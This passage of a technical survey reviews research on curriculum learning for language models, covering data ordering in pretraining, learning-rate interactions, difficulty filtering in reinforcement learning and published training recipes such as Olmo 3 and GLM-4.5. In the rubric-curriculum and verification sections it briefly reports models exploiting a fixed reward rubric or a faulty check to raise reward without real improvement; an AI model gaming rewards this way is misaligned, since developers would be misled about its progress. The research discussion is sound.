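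The method comes from boosting, an older technique that combines many weak models into a strong one. It trains models in rounds, and at the end all of them vote on every answer. In each round, the existing models answer a batch of problems and the automatic check marks their answers. The learner then selects problems for the teacher, weighting each by how likely the next model's vote is to decide the final result. A problem has little weight if the models will almost certainly outvote any mistake on it, or if too many have already failed it for the vote to come out right. A new model trains on the teacher's solutions until it gets about 75% of this selection right. Reaching a fixed accuracy like this takes only about d solutions, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

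A second result covers reinforcement learning, with a pretrained model in place of the teacher. For every problem, this model must produce the correct solution with a probability of at least 1/C. The number of answers that have to be sampled then falls from about

d·C/ε to d·C + d/ε.

With d = 100, C = 1,000 and an error rate of 1%, this is a drop from 10 million to 110,000. The learner searches extensively for rare correct answers only on the few problems it selects.

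These savings depend on strong assumptions: the automatic check never makes a mistake, each problem has only one correct answer, at least one of the possible models solves every problem, and the models are deterministic (they always give the same answer to the same problem). Rajaraman and colleagues extend the teacher result to models that sample their answers, but guarantee only that the learner is right at least 60% of the time on nearly all problems. The saving also applies only to final answers. If every reasoning step must match the teacher's, the learner again needs about d/ε solutions, because the check can't detect a faulty step.

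The result doesn't support starting with easy problems, because the learner selects problems where another model would make a difference, whatever their difficulty. It also doesn't help with problems the model never solves, for which C is infinite. Rajaraman and colleagues write that their method "simply gives up" on those. They note that some existing systems already use a rough version of the idea by discarding problems the model always or never solves.

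*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problems that their first paper leaves unsolved. It studies computations of T steps, such as adding a long series of numbers while keeping only the last digit. The learner cuts a long computation into short blocks, learns to solve those, and joins them together. The pretrained model then has to succeed only on blocks of a shorter length B, which is much easier than completing all T steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, but 10 steps about once in three.

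The proof assumes that every step follows the same rule and that the current state contains everything that matters from earlier steps. A running total meets both conditions, but a competition problem usually doesn't, because a late step may depend on an observation from much earlier. It is therefore unclear how a learner would divide such a problem into blocks that it could solve separately.

### Training on the model's own answers

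In a related experiment, a model learned to solve harder problems by training on its own answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, first trained a 14-million-parameter model from scratch on two million additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. They then had it answer 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and trained it on those answers as if they were correct, repeating this with one more digit each time. The model ended up adding 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits. Another model, which started by copying strings of up to 10 digits, could copy more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

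The method works because a model that has mastered problems of one length often gets slightly longer ones right. Training on these mostly correct answers makes it reliable at the new length, and it can then attempt the next one. Training must go from easy to hard here. The training answers for 50-digit additions don't exist until the model has learned to add 49-digit numbers, so there is no full dataset to shuffle at the start.

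The method is risky because the model's mistakes become training data. If each round's answers were 1% less accurate than those of the round before, only 43% would be correct after the 84 rounds needed to get from 16 digits to 100. The decline can be much faster, because a model that trains on wrong answers makes more mistakes in the next round. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche", and it made the unfiltered version of the method fail on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze.

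They prevented it with two filters that don't require the correct answers. One removes answers based on their length, and the other uses a majority vote. Filtering was enough for the models to go far beyond their original training problems on these tasks. However, a vote can't remove a mistake that most attempts share, such as the mixed-up units in the robot and hallway problem.

Lee and colleagues also found that the difficulty has to rise in a controlled way, or the method can fail completely. In their addition experiment, they set the increase in advance at one digit per round. Models could often cope with larger increases in later rounds, which would be a reason to let the pace depend on performance. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved faster and further on several tasks than models trained from scratch. This fits what Hase and colleagues suggested, that pretraining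 reduces the need for a curriculum, but the pretrained models still went through the lengths in order.

### Stories and health advice

All of these methods rely on tasks with a definite right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to short stories and health questions, where no program can check the answer. It trains the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. The judge compares them in pairs on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats.

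The curriculum starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 updates. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This is a curriculum only in a loose sense, because the prompts don't get harder.

Motwani and colleagues change the criteria during training because a model can learn to exploit a fixed set. When they trained with a fixed rubric (a list of criteria) and a single score for each answer, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the stories, as judged by a stronger model, stopped improving. When they trained on one criterion at a time, overall quality peaked after about 100 updates and then fell, even though performance on that criterion kept rising. They therefore chose to change the criteria every 100 updates, regardless of the model's progress during training.

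Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed, because pairwise judging was also new. The researchers tested the two parts separately, with GPT-5.2 as the judge of the stories:

| Training | Stories, win rate against the original model | Health questions, gain in score |
|---|---|---|
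| fixed rubric, single scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| fixed rubric, pairwise judging | 69.6% | not reported |
| growing rubric, single scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| growing rubric, pairwise judging | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, pairwise judging accounts for most of the gain. The growing rubric adds another 4.3 points, but this difference could be due to chance because each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, with every pair judged seven times. On another writing benchmark, pairwise judging with the fixed rubric scored slightly higher than the full method. For health questions, the growing rubric seems to matter more than pairwise judging. The researchers suggest that the health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are concrete enough that scoring each answer on its own works well.

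The order of the criteria hardly seems to matter. Three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on the same story benchmark, and none did worse than the order in the main experiment. If the growing rubric helps, it is probably because the target changes before the model can exploit it, rather than because the criteria progress from easy to hard.

### What people still have to build

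These systems schedule the difficulty, and some also choose the problems, but a person still has to build the generator. Zeng and colleagues tried having the best language models available to them write environments. The models struggled to produce unambiguous questions, reliable generators and checks that could handle every form of answer, so the researchers built all 400 environments by hand. Newer models may do better. Some of the environments depend on a trick that takes expertise to find. For example, integrals can be very hard to compute, so instead of solving one, the generator differentiates a random function and asks the model to recover the original.

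Someone also has to decide what makes a problem harder. Zeng and colleagues tried to ensure that anyone who can solve a problem at one level can also solve the problems below it, for example by making the lists to be sorted longer at each level. Even so, each environment has its own scale. Level 10 means a list of about eight numbers in the sorting environment, and a network of 13 points in the environment where the task is to find a route through every point. A developer with a fixed collection of competition problems has no such setting and can only select or reorder the problems.

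*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that needs no difficulty scale. It saves the beginnings of the model's successful solutions and starts new attempts from them during training. It estimates the chance of success, p, from each starting point and starts more often from those where √(p(1 − p)) is large, meaning the outcome is most uncertain. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the method estimates that the chance rises in a straight line from 10% at the start of a successful solution to 100% at the end, so it most often starts a little before the middle. As the model improves, the most used starting points move back towards the original question. The method did better than ordinary GRPO on most of the mathematics and planning benchmarks. If the model almost never succeeds, though, the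 developer may have to supply expert solutions at first.

A developer must also set the values in the rule for raising the difficulty. *RLVE* uses a threshold of 90% and *REASONING GYM* one of 70%, but these experiments don't show which would suit her task. A high threshold keeps the model on problems it has nearly mastered, while a low one may move it on before it is ready. She also has to choose how many answers to collect before each decision and how many earlier levels to keep. These values are easier to reuse than a schedule, since Zeng and colleagues used the same ones in all 400 environments.

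The check on the model's answers may be the hardest part to replace. An adaptive rule uses it both to reward the model and to decide when to make the problems harder. If the check accepts wrong answers, the model can advance to harder problems by exploiting it, and the software will record this as progress. Zeng and colleagues leave both the check and the control of difficulty as open problems for creative writing and long research reports. Motwani and colleagues replaced the check with a model's judgment, but they still had to write the criteria by hand.

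## The order of data in pretraining

The remark by Hase and colleagues applies to models that are already pretrained. If pretraining works better with its text in a planned order, developers still need a curriculum at that earlier stage. Most pretraining text has no answers to check, so researchers usually judge its difficulty by easily measured properties such as vocabulary or length. A model that meets a problem too early in fine-tuning can see it again on the next pass, but in pretraining it usually sees each document only once.

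### Sorting ten billion tokens

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, pretrained over 200 models to test whether order matters. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The researchers scored the text in six ways:

- Compression ratio shows how repetitive a text is.
- Lexical diversity is the variety of its vocabulary.
- Flesch Reading Ease is a standard readability formula.
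- Fertility is the average number of tokens per word.
- Length is the number of tokens in the text.
- Perplexity is how badly an existing language model predicts the text.

None of this takes heavy engineering. Scoring all 10 billion tokens by any one measure took under half an hour on one machine and cost less than two dollars, while training a model on them took about 84 hours on an A100 GPU.

Some models trained on the text in strict order of its score. For others, the researchers split the text into ten equal groups and moved through them, either once or in ten rounds that each went from easy to hard. Other schedules took unequal amounts from the groups. One drew about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, so it changed the content of the training data as well as its order.

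Most of the sorted runs were ahead of random order early on. When the text was in strict order, the lead shrank after about 4 billion tokens, and the models finished level with the baseline or slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues report that curricula needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to reach the baseline's performance. The 45% figure comes from runs that reached 99.5% of the baseline's best score. For a full match, the largest saving was 41.7%, with the text sorted by compression ratio in ten rounds. That run also finished 2.2% above the baseline, the best score of its kind. Sorting by four of the six measures in ten rounds worked no better than random order or slightly worse.

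The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, some of which were too hard for models this small. In a check of its hardware, the team reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 19% on the harder ARC questions and 18% on another four-option test, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 49% on a two-option test, where guessing would give 50%. These three benchmarks therefore added little but noise to the average. However, the researchers repeated six of the strongest settings and the baseline, for three runs each, and the gains held on average.

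Models trained on text sorted by Flesch Reading Ease started below the baseline but kept improving to the end, and the best finished 1.6% ahead. The formula gives easy text a high score. Zhang and colleagues describe sorting by ascending score and don't mention reversing this one, so these models may have seen the hardest text first. That would explain the slow start, and one of the paper's better results would then support training from hard to easy rather than from easy to hard.

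### Choosing text or ordering it

A sorted run that peaks early has trained only on the easier text by then, so it may be ahead because it hasn't seen the harder text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took three curricula whose scores had peaked before the end. For each one, they shuffled the text used up to the peak and trained a new model on it. The models trained on shuffled text beat the ordinary random baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself, but the original sorted runs did better still.

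This is the study's best evidence for an effect of order, because both models trained on the same text. But the researchers chose each stopping point because the sorted run scored highest there. If scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, that choice favours the sorted run over its shuffled copy. The researchers also don't report how much of the original lead came from selection and how much from order.

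The study's largest gain has a similar problem. It came from using the curriculum as a warm-up, in which a model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by lexical diversity and then on another 10 billion in random order. The model finished 3.5% above the baseline if the second phase started from the best checkpoint of the first, and 2.6% above it if the second phase started from the last checkpoint. The best checkpoint had not trained on the hardest text, so the 3.5% partly reflects data selection. The 2.6% is a fairer measure of the effect of order, because that model had trained on all the text. Most of the study's percentages could be either relative gains or percentage points. The small model in the hardware check averaged about 47%, and a relative gain of 2.6% on that would be 1.2 points.

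### Four orders, six sizes of model

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for 300 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in a short run. The models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters and came from Pythia, a family built for research on training. The text came from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They cut it into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples.

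One order was random, and the others sorted the samples by the average age at which people learn their words, by how common their words are, or by the variety of their verbs. Verb variety is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs, so a sample with 100 verbs, 60 of them different, scores 60/10 = 6. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers had the resources to test only the random and verb-variety orders.

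To find out whether a curriculum changes the course of learning, the researchers calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint of the smallest models. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few recurring states. The runs passed through the same sequence of phases under every data order, but spent different amounts of time in them. This fits the older finding that similar image classifiers learn images in much the same order without a curriculum. However, the result comes from models with only 14 million parameters, and a fit with only five states could miss finer differences.

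Order did affect how stable training was. One measure was the gradient noise scale,

tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²,

where G is the average direction in which the training data pushes the weights and tr(Σ) is how much individual samples differ from it. The models with 14 to 70 million parameters had noisier training under random order. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order also led to late damage in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. The layer came to depend on a few dominant directions, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, began to rise again. None of this was visible in runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens. At 410 million parameters the differences had mostly disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat their 1-billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage.

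The effects on accuracy were uneven. On one type of question in a grammar test, the smallest model scored 54.6% after the verb curriculum and 42.4% after random order, but at 410 million parameters random order was slightly better (83.7% against 82.2%). Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. These figures come from the grammar questions with the largest differences, so they overstate the typical effect.

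They also ran the verb curriculum backwards on the 31-million-parameter model. The model lost most of its accuracy advantage, so the direction mattered. However, its output layer was still in better condition than under random order, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from starting with easy text.

### Code first, web pages last

Elgaar and Amiri warn that their curricula sorted the text by source as well as by difficulty. Code is easy for language models to predict, and most of its tokens are missing from the word lists behind two of the scores, so those tokens count as zero. Sorting by word frequency therefore put much of the code near the beginning, medical abstracts around the middle, and general web pages late. The very end contained junk, such as a sample of the letter A repeated.

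The scores do track difficulty for the model, correlating with its loss on the samples at 0.62 to 0.76. Some of this agreement reflects differences between sources. A developer who moved all the code to the start, without scoring anything, might get part of the same effect. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source, which would keep the mix of sources constant while the difficulty rises. They didn't test this, so their results can't show that difficulty caused the effect.

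### When the learning rate shrinks

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers normally raise it briefly at the start of pretraining and then lower it. Large steps let the model improve quickly, but they also make the weights jump around with the contents of each batch. Smaller steps at the end average out this noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, describe lowering the rate to 10% of its peak along a cosine curve as common practice. In their tests, lowering it in a straight line to zero worked better. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained with cosine decay on 200 tokens per parameter.

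A shrinking learning rate changes what a curriculum does. Suppose a developer sorts her text into ten equal parts, and the rate falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The average rate is 0.95 for the first part and 0.05 for the last. The ten averages add up to 5, so the last part gets 0.05/5, or 1%, of the total step size. If she shuffled the text, every part would get 10%. The same calculation for other schedules, ignoring the brief rise at the start, gives:

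| Learning rate | Share of the first tenth | Share of the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 10% | 10% |
| straight line to zero | 19% | 1% |
| cosine, down to 10% of the peak | 18% | 2% |
| constant, then a fall to almost zero over the last 18% of training | 11% | 2% |
| constant, then a fall to a third of the peak over the last 18% | 11% | 5% |

Two runs on the same documents can therefore weight them very differently. When the learning rate decays, an easy-to-hard curriculum partly filters out the hardest text, which helps if that text is junk but wastes it if it is valuable. Zhang and colleagues used a constant learning rate, and their models got worse late in training when the highest-perplexity text, which they suspect is noisy, came last. The same order might have done less damage with a decaying rate.

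The best place for high-quality data depends on step size and on how much later updates can overwrite what the model learned from it. Text at the very end moves the model least, but no later updates can overwrite it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) introduces a way to find the best compromise. The researchers tested a finished model on the batches it had trained on, to see which parts of training it retained best. They then trained a series of models, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run. The best place for the data was where the original model had retained the most. With a learning rate that falls in sudden steps, this could be well before the end.

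### Saving the best text for last

*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the conflict between data order and learning rate decay. The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted by quality instead of difficulty. A small classifier scored each document by its similarity to example chatbot answers and to popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The idea is to put the best text last, when the model is least likely to forget it.

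At a constant learning rate, ordering the data from low to high quality gave a much lower loss than random order, and ordering it from high to low gave a higher loss than random order. When the rate decayed, the advantage of low-to-high order mostly disappeared, and it shrank further with longer or deeper decay. But the loss was measured on the highest-scoring documents in a separate part of the collection. A model that has just trained on similar documents at a rate that hasn't decayed will do well on them, so this test favoured low-to-high order when the rate was constant.

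Benchmark scores are a fairer test. These are the averages over eight benchmarks, in percent:

| Learning rate | Random order | Low to high quality |
|---|---|---|
| cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| constant, then decay near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The bottom row shows the method that Luo and colleagues propose, which averages the weights of several checkpoints. Averaging reduces noise much as decay does, but the model can keep taking large steps while it trains on the best text. With this method, the curriculum gained a full point. However, the proper comparison for a developer is with the best random-order run, which used decay, and the curriculum beat that run by only 0.39 points. The cosine row doesn't fit the explanation well, because the curriculum gained 0.60 points there even though the learning rate fell throughout.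 With one score per setting and no error bars, differences this small may be due to chance.

The gain was larger when most of the text was low quality. In a run with 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text and 5 billion of high-quality text, sorting combined with checkpoint averaging beat the standard method by 1.20 points. Sorting only the high-quality part gained nothing. Luo and colleagues also tried decaying the learning rate less, and the curriculum worked best when the rate ended at about a third of its peak. With averaging, the best version beat the standard method by about 1.7 points in the mixed-quality setting, though they found it by trying several final rates and comparing scores on the same benchmarks.

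They suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from curricula because they used learning-rate schedules tuned for random order. They count *Beyond Random Sampling* among the studies that used cosine decay, but Zhang and colleagues report using a fixed learning rate. The fixed rate may be one reason their curricula did comparatively well.

### Changing the order and the rate together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that changing the learning rate can reverse which data order is best. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued with another 21 billion tokens, part of which was mathematics. In every comparison, they kept the amount of mathematics fixed and changed only its timing.

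Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the data in continued training. It can be all of the data in the last 10% of steps, or half of the data in the last 20%. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the average mathematics token trains at 5% of the peak rate in the first case and at 10% in the second. The experiments were consistent with this: when the rate decayed throughout, the model predicted mathematics better at the end of training if the mathematics had been spread out and mixed with web text. With a constant rate, early tokens don't train at a higher rate than later ones, and the model has more time to forget them. Saving all the mathematics for last worked better in that case.

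Results were best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics was introduced and fell only near the end. The best decay covered the last 40% of the period with mathematics if the share of mathematics jumped to its final level, and the last 20% if the share rose gradually. A second model with 3 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each token, showed the same pattern, but its best decay periods were shorter.

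A smaller comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) suggests the same. The developers raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This gave their best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but with cosine decay the result was slightly worse than without the extra curated text. They suspect that cosine decay had left the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new mix.

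These experiments also show a problem with comparing data orders under a single learning-rate schedule. The comparison is biased toward random order if the schedule was tuned for it, and toward the curriculum if the rate is constant. A fair test would tune the schedule separately for each order and then compare the best results.

### Would it matter for a frontier model?

No public experiment compares data orders near frontier scale. In these studies of easy-to-hard order, the largest model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion tokens, and the longest run, by Elgaar and Amiri, used 300 billion tokens. For the placement of high-quality data, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves* reaches 3.9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. By comparison, the main pretraining stage in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) used 10 trillion tokens. Solar Open 2's developer saved its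 best text for later stages, but without a shuffled control, we can't tell what the order contributed.

The gap exists partly because testing each order takes so much compute. Elgaar and Amiri's 1-billion-parameter model took 5,700 A100 hours to train on each order. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 13 million A100 hours per order, not counting runs to tune the learning rate.

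The stability benefits probably wouldn't carry over to larger models, because they seem to come from the limited capacity of very small ones and had nearly vanished at 410 million parameters. The speed-up from easy text is harder to judge. With lexical diversity as the measure, the warm-up gained 2.1% at 1 billion parameters and 2.0% at 3 billion, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model was still about 3.1 points ahead after 100 billion tokens. But all of these runs used a constant learning rate, so developers who lower the rate at the end of training, as most do, can't assume they would see the gain.

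The interaction with the learning rate is the effect most likely to carry over, because it follows from how updates work and has appeared in models of several sizes and designs. Developers may eventually avoid the conflict by no longer decaying the learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained at a constant rate. But the evidence for timing data around the learning rate comes almost entirely from experiments on quality and subject matter, so it gives developers a reason to plan when the model sees the best text but very little reason to sort the rest from easy to hard.

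## What developers' published training recipes do

Developers who publish their recipes carefully plan what data a model sees at each stage of training, but they seldom sort it from easy to hard. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones. In its "data curriculum", later stages concentrate on abilities such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. The developers selected data by difficulty only in the last stage, reinforcement learning.

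### Olmo 3 from the first token to the last update

The larger of the two base models has 32 billion parameters. It went through six stages to become Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers:

| Stage | Amount of training | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematical pages and papers |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | 27% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% written-out reasoning, 6% instructions, 5% PDFs |
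| Context extension | 100 billion tokens | 34% long documents, 66% mid-training data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples, two passes | prompts with reasoned answers from other models |
| Preference training (DPO) | up to 200,000 pairs, one pass | a strong and a weak model's answers to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 750 updates | about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat |

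The first three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and the other three took about nine days. The two mid-training runs differed only in their random seed, and the team averaged the resulting weights. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning on the same prompts for another 21 days, up to 2,300 updates. This raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 72.5% to 78.1%.

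In pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues scored each web page for quality with a classifier much like the one Luo and colleagues used to put the best text last. They used the scores to decide how often each page appeared, including up to seven copies of the best pages and leaving out the worst. Sorting by compressibility produced one of the better easy-to-hard results in *Beyond Random Sampling*, but Ettinger and colleagues used the measure to filter their long documents, discarding the most compressible fifth and the least compressible fifth.

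### Why the mathematics comes late

Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for holding some data back until mid-training. First, small sources have little effect among trillions of tokens. Their largest set of generated mathematics problems has 10.7 billion tokens, which is 11% of the mid-training mix but would have been 0.2% of the pretraining mix. Second, exercises and chat examples affect benchmark scores so strongly that including them in pretraining would have made it harder to test the other sources. Neither reason depends on the model being unready for this data earlier in training.

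The first reason is also incomplete. The model would see the same 10.7 billion tokens either way, so concentrating them at the end can help only if late data has more influence than earlier data.

During mid-training, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 69.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 23.5% to 59.8%. These gains can't be attributed to timing alone, because the data added at this stage was also new, and some of it closely resembled the tests. For one source, the team generated 100 variations of each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, one of the benchmarks in the group. To measure the effect of timing, they would have had to mix the same 100 billion tokens into pretraining and compare the results.

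They did test what the stage should contain, in runs of 100 billion tokens each. Adding written-out reasoning and instructions to an earlier version of the mix, while keeping its size constant, raised the average score from 48.8% to 50.7%. They also tried two lopsided mixes:

| Mid-training mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
| no mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5% | 11.9% | 78.1% |
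| no question-and-answer or instruction data | 60.8% | 35.6% | 69.6% |
| final mix | 57.3% | 31.2% | 77.4% |

A developer who wants all these abilities therefore has to include all these kinds of data, but the table doesn't show when.

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University staged their data in much the same way for a far larger model, with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training on 23 trillion tokens. Pretraining began with general documents and then increased the share of code, mathematics and science. Three mid-training stages followed, adding first whole code repositories, then generated reasoning, and finally long documents and records of AI agents using tools.

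GLM-4.5's learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by the end of mid-training, so the most carefully selected data came when updates were smallest. Luo and colleagues argued that this wastes the best text. But in early experiments, the GLM team found that holding the rate constant for longer gave worse results on general benchmarks, and suspected that the model had learned too little during the constant phase. *GLM-4.5* gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't say whether the experiments used staged data, so the comparison doesn't directly test Luo and colleagues' argument.

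### Context length

Both teams also increased the model's context, the length of text it processes at once, during training. Olmo 3 went from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, and GLM-4.5 from 4,096 to 32,768 and then 131,072. The main reason for starting with short contexts is cost, although the order resembles a curriculum. In a standard attention layer, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a context eight times as long needs about eight times as many comparisons per token. Doing most of the training on short texts therefore saves money, even if long ones are no harder to learn from.

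Developers differ on how much data to use when extending a model's context window, and on when in training to do it. According to Ettinger and colleagues, some have used fewer than 20 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used 840 billion for V3.1. Meta extended the context of Llama 3.1 before mid-training, and Alibaba extended the context of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after it. Ettinger and colleagues also write that GLM-4.5's developers waited until after fine-tuning, but the model's own paper, *GLM-4.5*, places the extension in mid-training. If one order were much better, more developers would probably have adopted it by now.

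The long-context stage can also undo some of what a model learned in earlier stages. In a test with 10 billion tokens, scores on ordinary short tasks fell by 2.5 points when two-thirds of the mix was long documents and by 0.8 when one-third was. Ettinger and colleagues therefore chose about one-third. The larger model's mathematics score still fell from 69.7% to 61.4% during the extension, and the smaller one's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

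Another kind of length schedule limits how long the model's answers may be in reinforcement learning. Earlier work recommended starting with a low limit and raising it in stages. The GLM team compared this with allowing answers of up to 64,000 tokens from the beginning, and the staged version did worse. Their model had already learned to write answers of that length in fine-tuning. Under the lower limits, its answers became shorter and its performance dropped, and it never fully recovered after the limit rose. The comparison used a smaller experimental model, and *GLM-4.5* shows the results only as curves, but this is one of the few published cases in which a developer tested a staged schedule against a simpler one and chose the simpler one.

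### Filtering by pass rate

Difficulty matters most in reinforcement learning, where GRPO needs both right and wrong answers to a problem. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues had the model answer every prompt eight times before reinforcement learning and removed those it got right six or more times (a pass rate above 62.5%). Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, so this filter would remove 14% of the problems that the model solves half the time and keep 32% of those it solves three-quarters of the time.

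The rule has no lower limit, so problems the model failed eight times could stay in the data. A second mechanism, active sampling, handles these during training. It discards every group of answers with identical rewards and draws new prompts until the batch is full, so the model trains only on problems it currently solves some of the time. Difficulty therefore follows the model's progress to some extent, although the software doesn't rank the problems or move through levels.

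For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team reused the prompts they had filtered for the smaller one, to save time and computing power, and relied on active sampling for the rest of the filtering. They didn't test whether this did any harm. In a related experiment, they started reinforcement learning from the 7-billion-parameter model as it was before preference training. Filtering prompts by that version's own pass rates worked about as well as filtering them by the pass rates of the later, better version. The pass rates may not need to come from the exact model being trained, but these two versions were much more alike than a 7- and a 32-billion-parameter model are.

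*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which describes the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared several ways of filtering training problems. The developers measured the base model's pass rate on each problem over several attempts. Keeping only the problems that the model sometimes solved gave an average benchmark score of 60.24, higher than using all the problems. Within that set, training only on problems with pass rates below 50% gave 60.74, and training only on the easier ones gave 59.44.

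They also tried a curriculum of easy problems followed by hard ones, which did worse than training on the hard ones alone. They note that this contradicts most published results. One possible reason is that all the hard problems were within the model's reach, so it didn't need an easy stage to get its first rewards. The best and worst filters differed by only 1.3 points. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the same models repeatedly, the standard deviation was 1.5 points on one science benchmark and below 0.6 on most of the others. An average over many benchmarks should vary less, but repeating the training would add variation.

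Developers also filter data for supervised fine-tuning. The GLM team removed the half of their prompts with the shortest responses, using length as a sign of difficulty. This improved results in mathematics and science by 2% to 4%. Writing four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that removing the easiest examples helps when there is plenty of data. The GLM result doesn't support an easy-to-hard order, because the team removed the easier half before training.

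### Moderate problems first, very hard ones later

Among these recipes, *GLM-4.5* describes the clearest difficulty curriculum, which was used for reinforcement learning. The first stage used moderately difficult problems. The second used problems that the model failed in all eight of its attempts but solved at least once in 512. In the team's comparison on the 2024 AIME, a model that continued with moderate problems stopped improving, while one that switched to the very hard problems kept improving.

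Problems this hard give a weak training signal. If the model solves a problem once in 512 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 only 12% of the time. Finding such problems also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate may need hundreds of attempts. Screening 10,000 candidates could take up to five million answers.

The comparison shows that a model can run out of useful problems and that harder ones can help it start improving again. It doesn't show that the hard problems had to come second, because no run mixed them with the moderate ones from the start. The second stage also used only problems with verified answers, so the data may have become cleaner as well as harder. In a separate test on science questions, the team found that a small set checked by experts worked much better than a larger set of mixed quality. As with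 answer length, they ran the comparison on a smaller model and published only the curves.

Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, was still improving after 2,300 updates without a switch to harder problems. Active sampling may have partly replaced such a switch, because it drops problems as the model masters them and adds others as the model begins to solve them.

A pass rate measured before training gradually goes out of date, so some researchers measure it again during training. In their study on GSM8K, Li and colleagues tested the model every 50 updates by having it answer each problem in a diagnostic set eight times. If two further tests showed no improvement, training moved on to the next of five difficulty bands, starting from the best version so far. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) covers two models that process images as well as text. Their developers graded difficulty both before and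 during training, and continuously adjusted how often each difficulty category appeared rather than using fixed stages. A simple filter like active sampling also avoids wasting updates on examples that have become trivial, so it would be useful to compare such a filter with these adaptive curricula, using equal computation.

### Skills before whole tasks

Some recipes teach the parts of a task before the whole. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) tested this on an agent that writes weather reports using software tools. One version trained on component skills, such as getting data, before training on full reports, while the other started with full reports. Both used the same report data, rewards and number of report-stage updates, so the first version had more training overall.

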